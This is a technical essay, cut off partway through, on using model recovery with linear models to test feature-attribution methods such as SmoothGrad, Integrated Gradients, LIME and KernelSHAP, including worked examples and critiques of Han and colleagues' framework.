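# Model recovery as a check on feature-attribution methods

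## What it means for an explanation to recover a model

A post hoc explanation describes how a machine-learning model arrived at a prediction. It is produced after training, without changing the model. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for a single prediction. If a model predicts a country's life expectancy from twenty health and economic indicators, a feature attribution for one country in one year is a list of twenty numbers, and a large number should mean that the indicator mattered to the prediction. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the numbers form a heat map.

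Model recovery is a way of checking feature-attribution methods. The tester takes a model simple enough to read directly, usually a linear regression, runs the method on it as if it were a black box, and compares the result with the model. The reasoning is that if a method cannot recover a linear regression, there is little reason to trust it on a neural network.

Explanation methods are worth testing on models we already understand, because for other models nobody knows the right explanation. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wrote in *SmoothGrad* that heat maps have no ground truth to allow a quantitative evaluation, so they judged theirs by eye. They looked at whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, and whether, in a picture with a monkey and a spoon, the explanation for "monkey" fell on the monkey. But a network may really be using the background, in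 which case a map that highlights the background is accurate even if it looks wrong.

Numerical tests have the same problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered altering the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the score falls. But the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They also considered measuring how much of the attribution lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. If the network uses a leaf outside the box as well as the butterfly inside it, this test penalises a method for correctly showing that. No test they could think of separated the effects of altered data, flaws in the model and flaws in the attribution method, so they gave up on empirical tests and argued from axioms.

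Most of these difficulties disappear with a linear model. Take f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5. Raising x₁ by one raises the output by three, whatever the value of x₂ and the starting value of x₁. If an attribution contradicts that, the attribution is wrong. Lundberg and Lee (2017) state the premise in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." "The model itself" could still mean either the weights, 3 and −2, or the contributions 3x₁ and −2x₂ to a particular prediction, and the choice affects what counts as recovering the model.

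### Eight methods in outline

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (NeurIPS 2022), Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju worked out the check for eight widely used methods. Four of them use the model's gradient, the derivatives of its output with respect to the input features.

Vanilla Gradients is the plain gradient at the input being explained. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but a linear function approximates the network near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

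SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, and averages their gradients. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a network's derivatives can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so they thought an average over a small region would be more meaningful than the gradient at a single point. The resulting maps hardly changed beyond about 50 copies.

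Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues derived from their axioms, needs a baseline input, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two, so the attributions add up to the difference in output. The researchers wanted to fix a problem with plain gradients, which can be zero for a feature that affected the output. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the full change of 1 to x.

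The remaining four methods need only the model's outputs on altered inputs, not its gradients. Occlusion is the simplest. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image and monitored the classifier's output. For a table of numbers, the equivalent is to set one feature at a time to zero and record the drop in the model's output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME switches off random subsets of features, for example by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of nonzero coefficients,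 to ten in their simulated experiments, so that a person can take in the list.

KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression with different weights on the copies. Lundberg and Lee chose those weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be switched on. A copy with k of M features on gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With four features, a copy with one or three features on gets a weight of 1/4 and a copy with two on gets 1/8, so the copies with almost none or almost all of their features on count most.

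Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) introduced C-LIME, or continuous LIME, a variant for real-valued data, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. C-LIME replaces LIME's on/off switching with Gaussian noise around the input and fits an ordinary least-squares regression, with no distance weights and no cap on the number of coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same values as the sample grows if both use the same Gaussian, even though C-LIME doesn't use gradients.

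### Local function approximation

Han and colleagues extended this kind of result to all eight methods. They call the common procedure local function approximation, and it has few ingredients. There is the black-box model f, and there is an interpretable class G of simple models with the same inputs and outputs as f. There is the input x₀ whose prediction needs explaining. Random noise ξ, drawn from a distribution Z, combines with x₀ by some operation, usually addition or multiplication, to give a perturbed input x_ξ. A loss ℓ measures how far a candidate g is from f under that noise. The explanation is the candidate with the smallest expected loss:

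g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

In principle, each method compares every simple model in G and selects the one, g*, that best approximates f near x₀. For all eight methods, G is the class of linear models, and the attribution is the weight vector of g*.

The loss must be valid, which Han and colleagues define as having an expected value of zero if and only if f and g agree at every perturbed input that Z can produce. Squared error between the outputs of f and g meets this condition. The gradient-matching loss, the squared distance between the gradients of f and g with respect to the noise, meets it only up to a constant. Two functions with identical gradients can still differ by a fixed amount, so the fit returns the weights of a linear model but not its intercept. Han and colleagues therefore set the intercept to f(0).

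A loss that compares only the sizes of gradients is invalid, because it can reach zero when the recovered weight is +2 and the model's weight is −2. This matters in practice because Simonyan and colleagues showed absolute values in their heat maps. The version of Vanilla Gradients in the table below keeps the signs.

| Method | Perturbed input | Noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x₀ + ξ | Normal(0, σ²) | Squared error |
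| SmoothGrad | x₀ + ξ | Normal(0, σ²) | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla Gradients | x₀ + ξ | Normal(0, σ²), with σ shrinking to 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | ξx₀ | Uniform(0, 1) | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | ξx₀ | Uniform(a, 1), with a rising to 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | x₀ ⊙ ξ | Vectors of 0s and 1s, exponential kernel | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x₀ ⊙ ξ | Vectors of 0s and 1s, Shapley kernel | Squared error |
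| Occlusion | x₀ ⊙ ξ | Vectors with a single 1, at random | Squared error |

The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication, so a 0 in ξ sets a feature to zero and a 1 leaves it unchanged. A kernel here is the rule that determines how often, or with what weight, each pattern of 0s and 1s enters the fit.

In the SmoothGrad row, g is the linear function whose gradient is closest, on average, to the gradient of f at copies of x₀ with added Gaussian noise. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, its weight vector w, so the best w is the vector with the smallest average squared distance to the gradients of f at the noisy copies. That vector is the mean of those gradients, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise scale σ shrinks to zero, the copies collapse onto x₀ and the mean becomes the plain gradient, which gives the Vanilla Gradients row.

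In the Integrated Gradients row, the noise is a random factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the input x₀, so the perturbed inputs lie on the line from zero to x₀ (the table assumes a baseline of zero). By the chain rule, differentiating with respect to the noise produces an extra factor of x₀, which is why the method multiplies by the input.

The proofs behind the table contain some fine print. For Occlusion, the quantity that g has to match is the drop in output when one feature goes to zero, and not the output itself. More important, for all five multiplicative methods the loss evaluates g at the noise ξ and not at the perturbed input. Zero loss then means that f at the perturbed input equals g at ξ, which is not the agreement that the validity condition asks for. Read strictly, these five rows use a loss that the framework's own definition rules out. Han and colleagues trace to this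 choice the fact that on real-valued data the five return a linear model's contributions instead of its weights. (The Gaussian rows make the same substitution harmlessly, because adding x₀ to the argument only shifts a linear g by a constant.)

Han and colleagues make a related complaint about LIME's original setup. It fits a g that takes 0s and 1s to an f that takes real numbers, which they say is not proper function approximation because the two functions have different domains. As far as they know, LIME's implementations also don't hold back any of the perturbed copies to check the fit, so g may overfit to a small sample.

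To check the table numerically, Han and colleagues explained 100 test points with seven of the methods, running each one first with Captum, Meta's library of explanation methods, and then by minimising the corresponding loss in the framework. For a network with three hidden layers that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data, the two outputs were very close for each method.

Some well-known attribution methods do not approximate the function a model computes. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT, for example, can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. A method whose output depends on more than the function cannot be approximating it.

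### The definition of model recovery

Han and colleagues then propose model recovery as a "guiding principle" for choosing among methods. When f belongs to G, a method in the framework performs model recovery for a given type of noise, such as Gaussian or uniform, if at least one noise distribution Z of that type makes the fit return g* = f.

The condition that f belongs to G limits the test to models that the surrogate can express. Since the eight methods all fit linear surrogates, the test case for them is a linear f. Run them on a decision tree and the definition is silent, because no linear function equals the tree and there is nothing for the method to return. (For an f outside G, the same paper has a no free lunch theorem, by which an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other.)

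The noise type is held fixed because changing it would change the method. LIME works by switching features off. If it fails on real-valued data, substituting Gaussian noise would not make LIME succeed, because the result would be a different method, close to C-LIME.

However, a method needs to recover f under only one distribution within the type, and the tester may choose the most favourable. A method that returns f at one noise level and something else at another still passes. The definition also uses the expected loss, as if the method could draw unlimited perturbations. We can therefore infer rather little from a pass about a particular run with default settings. A failure is more informative, at least about the procedure as specified, because it means that no distribution within the type would have worked.

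Ribeiro and colleagues warned that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, and this is true for complex models. But if f belongs to G, then f itself has zero loss, so the minimizer g* must too. If the loss is also valid, g* agrees with f at every perturbed input. When both functions are linear, it is reasonable to demand that they match everywhere. Two linear functions that agree throughout a small ball around x₀ agree everywhere, because a few points spread in all directions determine every weight and the intercept. A linear surrogate that differs from f far from x₀ must therefore also differ from it near x₀.

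Han and colleagues require that the perturbations span the input domain of f. If the perturbations don't spread in all directions, g can match f on every perturbed input and still have the wrong weights. For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and x₀ = (1, 1), and let the noise multiply both features by the same random number t. Then f and g(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ both output 4t, so the squared error between them is zero for every t. The error doesn't reveal the wrong weights because all the perturbed inputs lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and f and g differ only off that line.

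Gaussian noise leaves no such gap, since even with a tiny σ it gives some probability to every region of the space. Fitting a linear f doesn't require this much coverage, but fitting a class of wavier functions can, because a sine wave may be zero at every point that on/off noise can reach.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that an explanation approximates the model comes from LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues defined an explanation as a member g of an interpretable class G, chosen to keep both its complexity and its unfaithfulness to the model f near the input small. They noted that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, which is roughly the situation the recovery check deliberately sets up.

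They also ran an early test similar to model recovery. On two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, they trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one review, so they knew which features were important. They then measured the share of those features that each explanation method found. LIME found more than 90 per cent for both kinds of model on both datasets. A procedure that removed one influential word at a time did substantially worse on the trees than on the regressions, because changing a single feature often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. This test is coarser than model recovery because it measures which features appear in the explanation but not whether their weights are right, so a feature with a weight of 3 would count as found even if the explanation gave it 0.3.

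In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proved a property they call proportionality: for a linear model with weight vector θ, both SmoothGrad and C-LIME return k(x)θ, the true weights times a single multiplier. They conceded that explaining one set of weights by another might look unnecessary, but suggested treating the result as a "sanity check" on explanation methods. By their account, Garreau and von Luxburg had proved a weaker version in 2020, in which each feature may have its own multiplier. This difference matters because multiplying feature i's weight by x_i turns it into a contribution.

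Han and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, kept the phrase "sanity check", which is also the name of a different test that randomises a network's parameters. Their version is stricter because recovery requires g* = f, whereas proportionality allows a common multiplier. They also extended the earlier paper's remark about two methods into a recommendation that practitioners should in general choose methods that recover the model for their type of input, whether real-valued, binary or discrete.

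## A linear model with real-valued inputs

On a linear model with real-valued inputs, the eight methods give two answers. For f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ and the input x = (2, −1, 0), the output is 6 + 2 + 0 = 8. Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, (3, −2, 0.5). Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP return the contributions, which are (6, 2, 0) if the baseline is zero. Han and colleagues count only the weights as model recovery.

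The two lists differ in more than scale. The second feature has a weight of −2 but a contribution of +2, because its value here is negative. The third feature has a weight of 0.5 but contributes zero, because x₃ is zero here.

### Adding noise to the input

Vanilla Gradients returns the derivatives of f, which are 3, −2 and 0.5. SmoothGrad gives the same values from a single noisy copy of the input, whatever the amount of noise, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere.

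For C-LIME, the outputs at the noisy points follow a linear function exactly, so the least-squares fit has no error. The function has three weights and an intercept, so four points are enough to find them if the points don't all lie in one plane.

The example has no intercept. If f ended in "+ 5", the gradient would not include the 5, and Han and colleagues would recover it as f(0). Someone who already has the prediction at x could also find the intercept by subtracting the sum of the weighted inputs from it, which gives 13 − 8 = 5.

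C-LIME can fit the intercept directly, and the proofs of Agarwal and colleagues include one. The appendix of Han and colleagues leaves it out, which causes two small problems. They evaluate g at the noise ξ, so in the example the regression has to match 8 + 3ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ + 0.5ξ₃ with v₁ξ₁ + v₂ξ₂ + v₃ξ₃. The best coefficients are still (3, −2, 0.5) in expectation, because the noise has mean zero, but the smallest possible expected loss is 8² = 64 instead of zero. In a finite sample, the noise doesn't average to exactly zero, so the constant 8 also shifts the fitted weights. Giving g an intercept solves both problems.

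Unsigned gradients return (3, 2, 0.5) for this model regardless of the noise, so they can't recover the coefficient −2. The contribution of x₂ also happens to be +2 here, but at x₂ = −4 it would be 8, while the unsigned gradient would still be 2.

### Why SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree

SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation even on functions that aren't linear. The proof by Agarwal and colleagues relies on Stein's lemma, a fact about the normal distribution. Let a be a random point drawn from a normal distribution with mean x and covariance matrix Σ. For any f that is differentiable almost everywhere and whose derivatives have finite expected size, the lemma states that

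cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)].

The left side is a vector whose i-th entry is the covariance between feature i and the output. In one dimension, the lemma follows from integration by parts. The normal density p with variance σ² satisfies (a − x)p(a) = −σ²p′(a). Multiplying both sides by f(a) and integrating gives the covariance on the left. On the right, integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f, leaving σ² E[f′(a)].

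SmoothGrad's expected output is E[∇f(a)], so by the lemma it equals Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

C-LIME chooses w and b to minimise E[(w·a + b − f(a))²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

E[aaᵀ]w + bx − E[f(a)a] = 0.

Substituting the expression for b and rearranging gives

(E[aaᵀ] − xxᵀ)w = E[f(a)a] − E[f(a)]x.

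The bracket on the left is the covariance matrix Σ, and the right side is cov(a, f(a)). So w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), which is exactly SmoothGrad's expected output.

For a linear model f(x) = θ·x + b, the covariance between the noisy input a and the output f(a) is Σθ, where Σ is the covariance of the noise. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the true weights θ for any input and any Σ.

The inverse is needed because the noise can be correlated across features. Suppose each feature's noise has variance 1 and the noise in x₁ and x₂ has covariance 0.5. In the running example, the covariances between the features and the output are then (2, −0.5, 0.5). The first entry is 3 − 1 because x₁ tends to rise with x₂, and x₂ lowers the output. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ removes this effect and gives back (3, −2, 0.5).

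The proportionality result of Agarwal and colleagues allows a multiplier k(x) in front of the weights, which is 1 for a plain linear model. The theorem includes the multiplier because the proof also covers functions that pass a linear score through a curve, as logistic regression does. For these functions, the chain rule multiplies every weight by the slope of the curve.

A penalty on large coefficients, which is common in regression software, would prevent exact recovery. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, Agarwal and colleagues show that C-LIME converges to (Σ + λI)⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)). If every feature's noise has variance σ², this is the true weight vector times σ²/(σ² + λ). With σ² = λ, the attributions in the example are (1.5, −1, 0.25), half of each weight. The multiplier approaches 1 as the noise increases but never reaches it, so penalised C-LIME fails the recovery test but still satisfies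 proportionality. If the features have different noise variances, it fails proportionality too, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients of less noisy features more.

For nonlinear functions, the two methods agree only as the number of perturbations grows. Agarwal and colleagues measured how fast this happens on small neural networks trained on three datasets: simulated data with two features, bankruptcies of Polish companies, and visits to online shops. The average L1 distance between the two explanations (the sum of the absolute differences) was very small by about 100 perturbations, far fewer than their theoretical bounds require. It shrank faster with less noise, whereas the bound for C-LIME grows as the noise goes to zero. They suspect that this mismatch comes from the worst-case analysis in their proof.

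### Multiplying the input by noise

The remaining five methods all arrive at (6, 2, 0), though their calculations look quite different.

Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient (3, −2, 0.5) by the input x = (2, −1, 0), feature by feature, which gives (6, 2, 0). Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient between zero and x by the change in each feature. The average gradient is also (3, −2, 0.5), so the result is the same.

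Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero. Without x₁, the output falls from 8 to 2, a drop of 6. Without x₂, it falls from 8 to 6, a drop of 2. The third feature is already zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

LIME and KernelSHAP multiply each feature by a 0 or a 1. The output of f is then 6ξ₁ + 2ξ₂ + 0ξ₃, where ξᵢ is the switch for feature i. This is exactly linear in the switches, so a regression on them returns 6, 2 and 0 however it weights the different patterns, provided the sample has enough variety. The Shapley calculation gives the same numbers because switching on x₁ adds 6 regardless of what else is on. (LIME's standard software sorts real-valued features into bins before any of this happens, and its output is different again.)

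All five answers depend on the baseline. For the same model and input, changing the baseline from zero to (1, 1, 1) makes the contributions 3 × (2 − 1) = 3, −2 × (−1 − 1) = 4 and 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5. The second feature now has the largest contribution, and the third has a negative contribution although its weight is positive.

| What the method returns | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
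| C-LIME with an L2 penalty, σ² = λ | 1.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Unsigned gradients | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The five multiplicative methods, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| The five multiplicative methods, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |

### Repairing the loss

Han and colleagues attribute this to the loss, in which f and g receive different inputs, rather than to the multiplication. In the example, f receives 2ξ₁, −ξ₂ and 0, while g receives ξ₁, ξ₂ and ξ₃. Because g does not receive the feature values, its coefficients have to include them as factors, and they come out as 6, 2 and 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) writes the losses of LIME and KernelSHAP in the same form, with the original features as inputs to f and the simplified ones as inputs to the surrogate.

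The repair is to evaluate both functions at the perturbed input. With gradient matching, the loss for a candidate with weights (v₁, v₂, v₃) becomes

(6 − 2v₁)² + (2 + v₂)².

The loss is zero at the correct weights, v₁ = 3 and v₂ = −2. According to Han and colleagues, the repair turns Gradient × Input into Vanilla Gradients, and Integrated Gradients into the average gradient along the path, without the final multiplication by the input. With the same substitution in the squared error, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion return weights for a linear f.

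But v₃ doesn't appear in the repaired loss. For a linear f, feature i contributes xᵢ²(wᵢ − vᵢ)² to the gradient-matching loss, which is zero for every vᵢ when xᵢ = 0. Since x₃ = 0 here, g could have a third weight of 0.5 or 500 and fit equally well. Han and colleagues write that the repair "would enable g* to recover f" without mentioning this exception. Their framework does require perturbations to span the input domain, and here they never leave the plane x₃ = 0. No distribution of multiplicative noise can move a feature away from zero, so the repaired methods still fail the recovery test at this input.

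The repaired formula for Integrated Gradients gets the third weight right, since the average gradient along the path is (3, −2, 0.5). Deriving the formula from the loss requires dividing by xᵢ², which isn't allowed when xᵢ is zero. The formula still works because it takes the derivative directly from the model, which is information the loss doesn't contain. Minimising the loss numerically, for example by gradient descent, would leave v₃ at its starting value.

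Values close to zero cause a milder version of the problem. With x₃ = 0.01, an error of 1 in the third weight adds only 0.0001 to the loss, and an optimiser may well stop before correcting it. Changing the baseline only moves the problem to features whose value equals the new baseline. Fitting one g to perturbations from several baselines would work better, because a feature would have to equal all of them before its weight couldn't be recovered.

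The main text and appendix of Han and colleagues' paper also define ξ differently for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. In the main text's summary table, ξ is a single random number that multiplies the whole input, while in the appendix's proofs it is a vector with one multiplier for each feature.

When ξ is a single number, the method can't recover the weights even after the repair. The output of f is 8ξ and that of g is (2v₁ − v₂)ξ, so any weights with 2v₁ − v₂ = 8 give zero loss, including (4, 0, 0) and (0, −8, 17). The fit determines only the sum of the contributions, not how it divides among the features. Without the repair, the loss is undefined, because g needs three inputs and ξ is one number.

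Vector noise solves this for linear f. But if the multipliers are independent, the perturbed inputs fill the whole box between zero and x, while Integrated Gradients uses only the box's diagonal. The two give the same result on a linear function, but not in general. On f(x) = x₁x₂² at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients returns (1/3, 2/3), which sums to the output of 1, while averaging over the box returns (1/3, 1/2), which sums to 5/6. The theorem seems to be true when read as a mixture of the two versions, in which one random number is copied into every position of the vector and the derivative is then taken with respect to each position separately. This gives Integrated Gradients exactly and, with the repaired loss, also determines the weight of every nonzero feature.

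### The life-expectancy experiment

Han and colleagues checked the split between weights and contributions on real data by explaining a linear regression. They reused the World Health Organization data, which has 2,938 observations from 193 countries between 2000 and 2015 and 20 real-valued features. They again applied the same seven methods (all but C-LIME) to 100 test points. The sampling methods used 1,000 perturbations per point, enough for their explanations to stabilize. For each point, they compared the explanation with the regression's weights and with the weights multiplied by the input.

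They measured closeness by L1 distance and by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. In the running example, the weights and the contributions are 7.5 apart in L1 distance and about 0.39 apart in cosine distance, on a scale from 0 to 2. L1 distance corresponds to the recovery standard and cosine distance to proportionality. An explanation that returned exactly half of every weight would satisfy proportionality, with a cosine distance of zero, but would fail recovery because its L1 distance would not be zero.

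SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients matched the weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input matched the weights multiplied by the input.

For a linear f, the algebra determines what each method returns, so only a software bug could have changed these results. The experiment is better read as a check on implementations and sampling error. For example, with 20 features, 1,000 random patterns of 0s and 1s are enough for LIME and KernelSHAP to get close to the contributions.

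The difference between weights and contributions is also at its mildest in Han and colleagues' example, because they rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, which left no negative inputs. A contribution could be smaller in magnitude than its weight but could not have the opposite sign, so the reversal of x₂ in the running example could not occur. The rescaling also makes the baseline odd. If zero stands for the lowest value in the data, as it usually does with such rescaling, the baseline is a country with both the lowest income and the lowest infant mortality.

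There appears to be no replication from 2025 or 2026. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) also fits a linear regression to WHO life-expectancy data, using 16 of the variables, but it compares ways of computing conditional Shapley values with one another and doesn't test whether any of them match the regression's weights.

Conditional Shapley values wouldn't match the contributions either. KernelSHAP as described so far switches a feature off by replacing its value, whereas the conditional version averages over the values the feature tends to take given the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Suppose f(x) = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal variables with a correlation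 of 0.8. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is then 0.4x₂, even though the model ignores x₂, because knowing x₂ helps to predict x₁.

### Is it unfaithful to return contributions?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, write that both SHAP and LIME recover the coefficients of a linear model, and they call such guarantees "reassuring sanity checks". Han and colleagues, by contrast, classify LIME and KernelSHAP as methods that don't recover a linear model on real-valued data. The two groups seem to agree on the mathematics but differ over whether returning wᵢxᵢ counts as recovering wᵢ.

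There is a good case that it should count. The contributions, 6 + 2 + 0, add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. The sum of the weights, 1.5, has no particular meaning. Someone who asks why the output is 8 and not 0 wants the contributions, and would have to multiply the weights by the inputs to get them. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) even calls each feature's contribution to the change in the prediction from its baseline value the canonical definition of attribution for linear models.

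Weights also depend on the units. If x₁ is a length, converting it from metres to centimetres reduces its weight from 3 to 0.03 but leaves its contribution at 6. Ranking features by the size of their weights can therefore be quite misleading unless the features share a scale, as they did in the life-expectancy experiment.

Any method that satisfies three widely used axioms must return contributions. The axioms, examined in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025), are completeness (the attributions sum to the change from the baseline), sensitivity (a feature that never affects the output gets zero) and linearity (the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions). In the running example, linearity lets us explain 3x₁, −2x₂ and 0.5x₃ separately and add the results. When the model is just 3x₁, the features x₂ and x₃ get zero by sensitivity,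 so by completeness x₁ gets the entire change from the baseline, which is 6. The same reasoning gives 2 for x₂ and 0 for x₃.

A method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity can't pass the recovery test on real-valued data unless every feature with a nonzero weight lies exactly one unit above its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy these axioms, and it would be strange to call it broken for returning the only answer they permit. One can still reject the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau find completeness and sensitivity too restrictive and keep only linearity.

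The case against contributions is that people use explanations to predict how changing an input would change the output, and contributions can mislead them. Someone who sees +2 for x₂ might expect the output to rise by 2 if x₂ rises by one, but it falls by 2. The zero for x₃ is also misleading, since raising x₃ by one would add 0.5. If the model decided on loans and x₃ were savings, an applicant with no savings would read that savings had contributed nothing to the decision, even though saving might be the easiest way to change it.

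Sarpong and Commey warn against this sort of reading. They distinguish attribution, which divides up one prediction, from how the prediction would change if one intervened on a feature, and they describe confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. They also think that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because the choice depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems too pessimistic for a linear model, where "What happens if x₂ rises by one?" and "How much of the 8 comes from x₂?" each have exactly one right answer. The only problem is that attributions are often shown in a heat map or bar chart with no indication of which question they answer.

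Another experiment by Han and colleagues shows how much the choice of explanation depends on the question. They scored explanations by altering the features that each one ranked highest or lowest and measuring how far the prediction moved. Contributions did best when features were set to zero, and gradients did best when Gaussian noise was added. They use this to illustrate their no free lunch theorem, but they report consistent results across all their models, including the linear regression, to which they say the theorem doesn't apply. For a linear model, the result has a simpler cause. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, and adding noise of size ε changes it by wᵢε, so each test ranks the features by the same formula as the explanations that score best on it.

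*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found a similar division in a study of a language model, although the evidence is less clean. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder as inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits the internal activity of a language model, here GPT-2 Small, into many separate components. On the classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input all reduce to a feature's weight times its distance from the baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed then increased 116 of the features one at a time inside the language model and recorded how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

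The classifier's weights had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects, while the contributions had one of −0.05. The contributions correlated better with the absolute size of the effects, at 0.26 against 0.10 for the weights. Both results are roughly what we would expect from the algebra. Increasing a feature moves a linear output in the direction of its weight, whatever the feature's current value. The size of the effect also depends on the feature's usual level of activity, because Xie and Al-Moubayed scaled each increase to that level, which is part of the contribution but not the weight.

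These numbers have two limitations. First, the effects come from the language model while the explanations describe the classifier, so an explanation could be perfectly accurate about the classifier and still score badly. Second, the contributions in this comparison are averaged over many reviews, which hides the fact that a feature's contribution can be positive in one review and negative in another. In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features from individual sentences and looked only at features that were active. The contributions for the particular sentence had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.31 for the averaged contributions.

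"Unfaithful" seems too strong a word for the contributions in general. A linear function of three on/off switches with coefficients (6, 2, 0) predicts f correctly for every combination of features set to zero or left unchanged. A reader who knows the input and the baseline can also turn most contributions back into weights, since 6/2 = 3 and 2/(−1) = −2. The reversed sign of x₂ is thus a labelling problem, and a chart that showed the value of x₂ next to its contribution would largely fix it.

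For the third feature, however, dividing the contribution by the distance from the baseline gives no answer, because both are 0. The model could have any weight on x₃ and the explanation would be the same. The recovery test therefore reveals a real loss of information, which is easy to miss in practice because a zero in a list of attributions looks like a finding that the feature doesn't matter.

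## Linear functions explained by LIME as it is implemented

In the previous section, LIME returned contributions because it multiplied each feature by 0 or 1. The standard LIME software uses a more complicated procedure for tables of real-valued features, and on a linear model it returns neither the weights nor the contributions.

Researchers call this version Tabular LIME. It first divides each feature's range into bins, by default four with edges at the quartiles of the training data. To make a synthetic example, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature, then draws a value from a normal distribution truncated to that bin. It samples each feature separately, so the synthetic examples don't preserve correlations between features in the training data. LIME makes 5,000 examples by default and records the model's output for each.

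Before fitting the surrogate, LIME replaces each sampled value with a 1 if it lies in the same bin as the input's own value, and with a 0 otherwise. An example with k features in other bins gets weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where ν is a setting called the bandwidth. LIME then uses weighted least squares to fit the outputs as a linear function of the 0s and 1s. (The software adds a small L2 penalty, which makes almost no difference with 5,000 examples.) The bins are meant to make explanations easier to read, since they let LIME report that "x₃ is between 1.5 and 7.8" mattered, and not just x₃.

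So f takes real numbers and g takes 0s and 1s, which is the mismatch Han and colleagues object to. Binning makes this mismatch worse than on/off switching does. When LIME only switches features on and off, each pattern of 0s and 1s stands for exactly one altered input, so g can match f on all of them. With bins, a 0 stands for any value in three bins. Two examples with the same pattern can therefore have different outputs under f, and g can't match both, even if f is linear. No f with real-valued inputs belongs to this G, so the recovery test doesn't strictly apply, but we can still ask how g's coefficients relate to f's weights.

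### A difference between two averages

In a regression on a single 0/1 variable, the coefficient is the average output where the variable is 1 minus the average output where it is 0. The same is true for each of several variables if they are independent, as they are here. For a linear f, the coefficient of feature i is therefore wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, aᵢ is its average sampled value inside the input's bin, and bᵢ is its average sampled value outside the bin.

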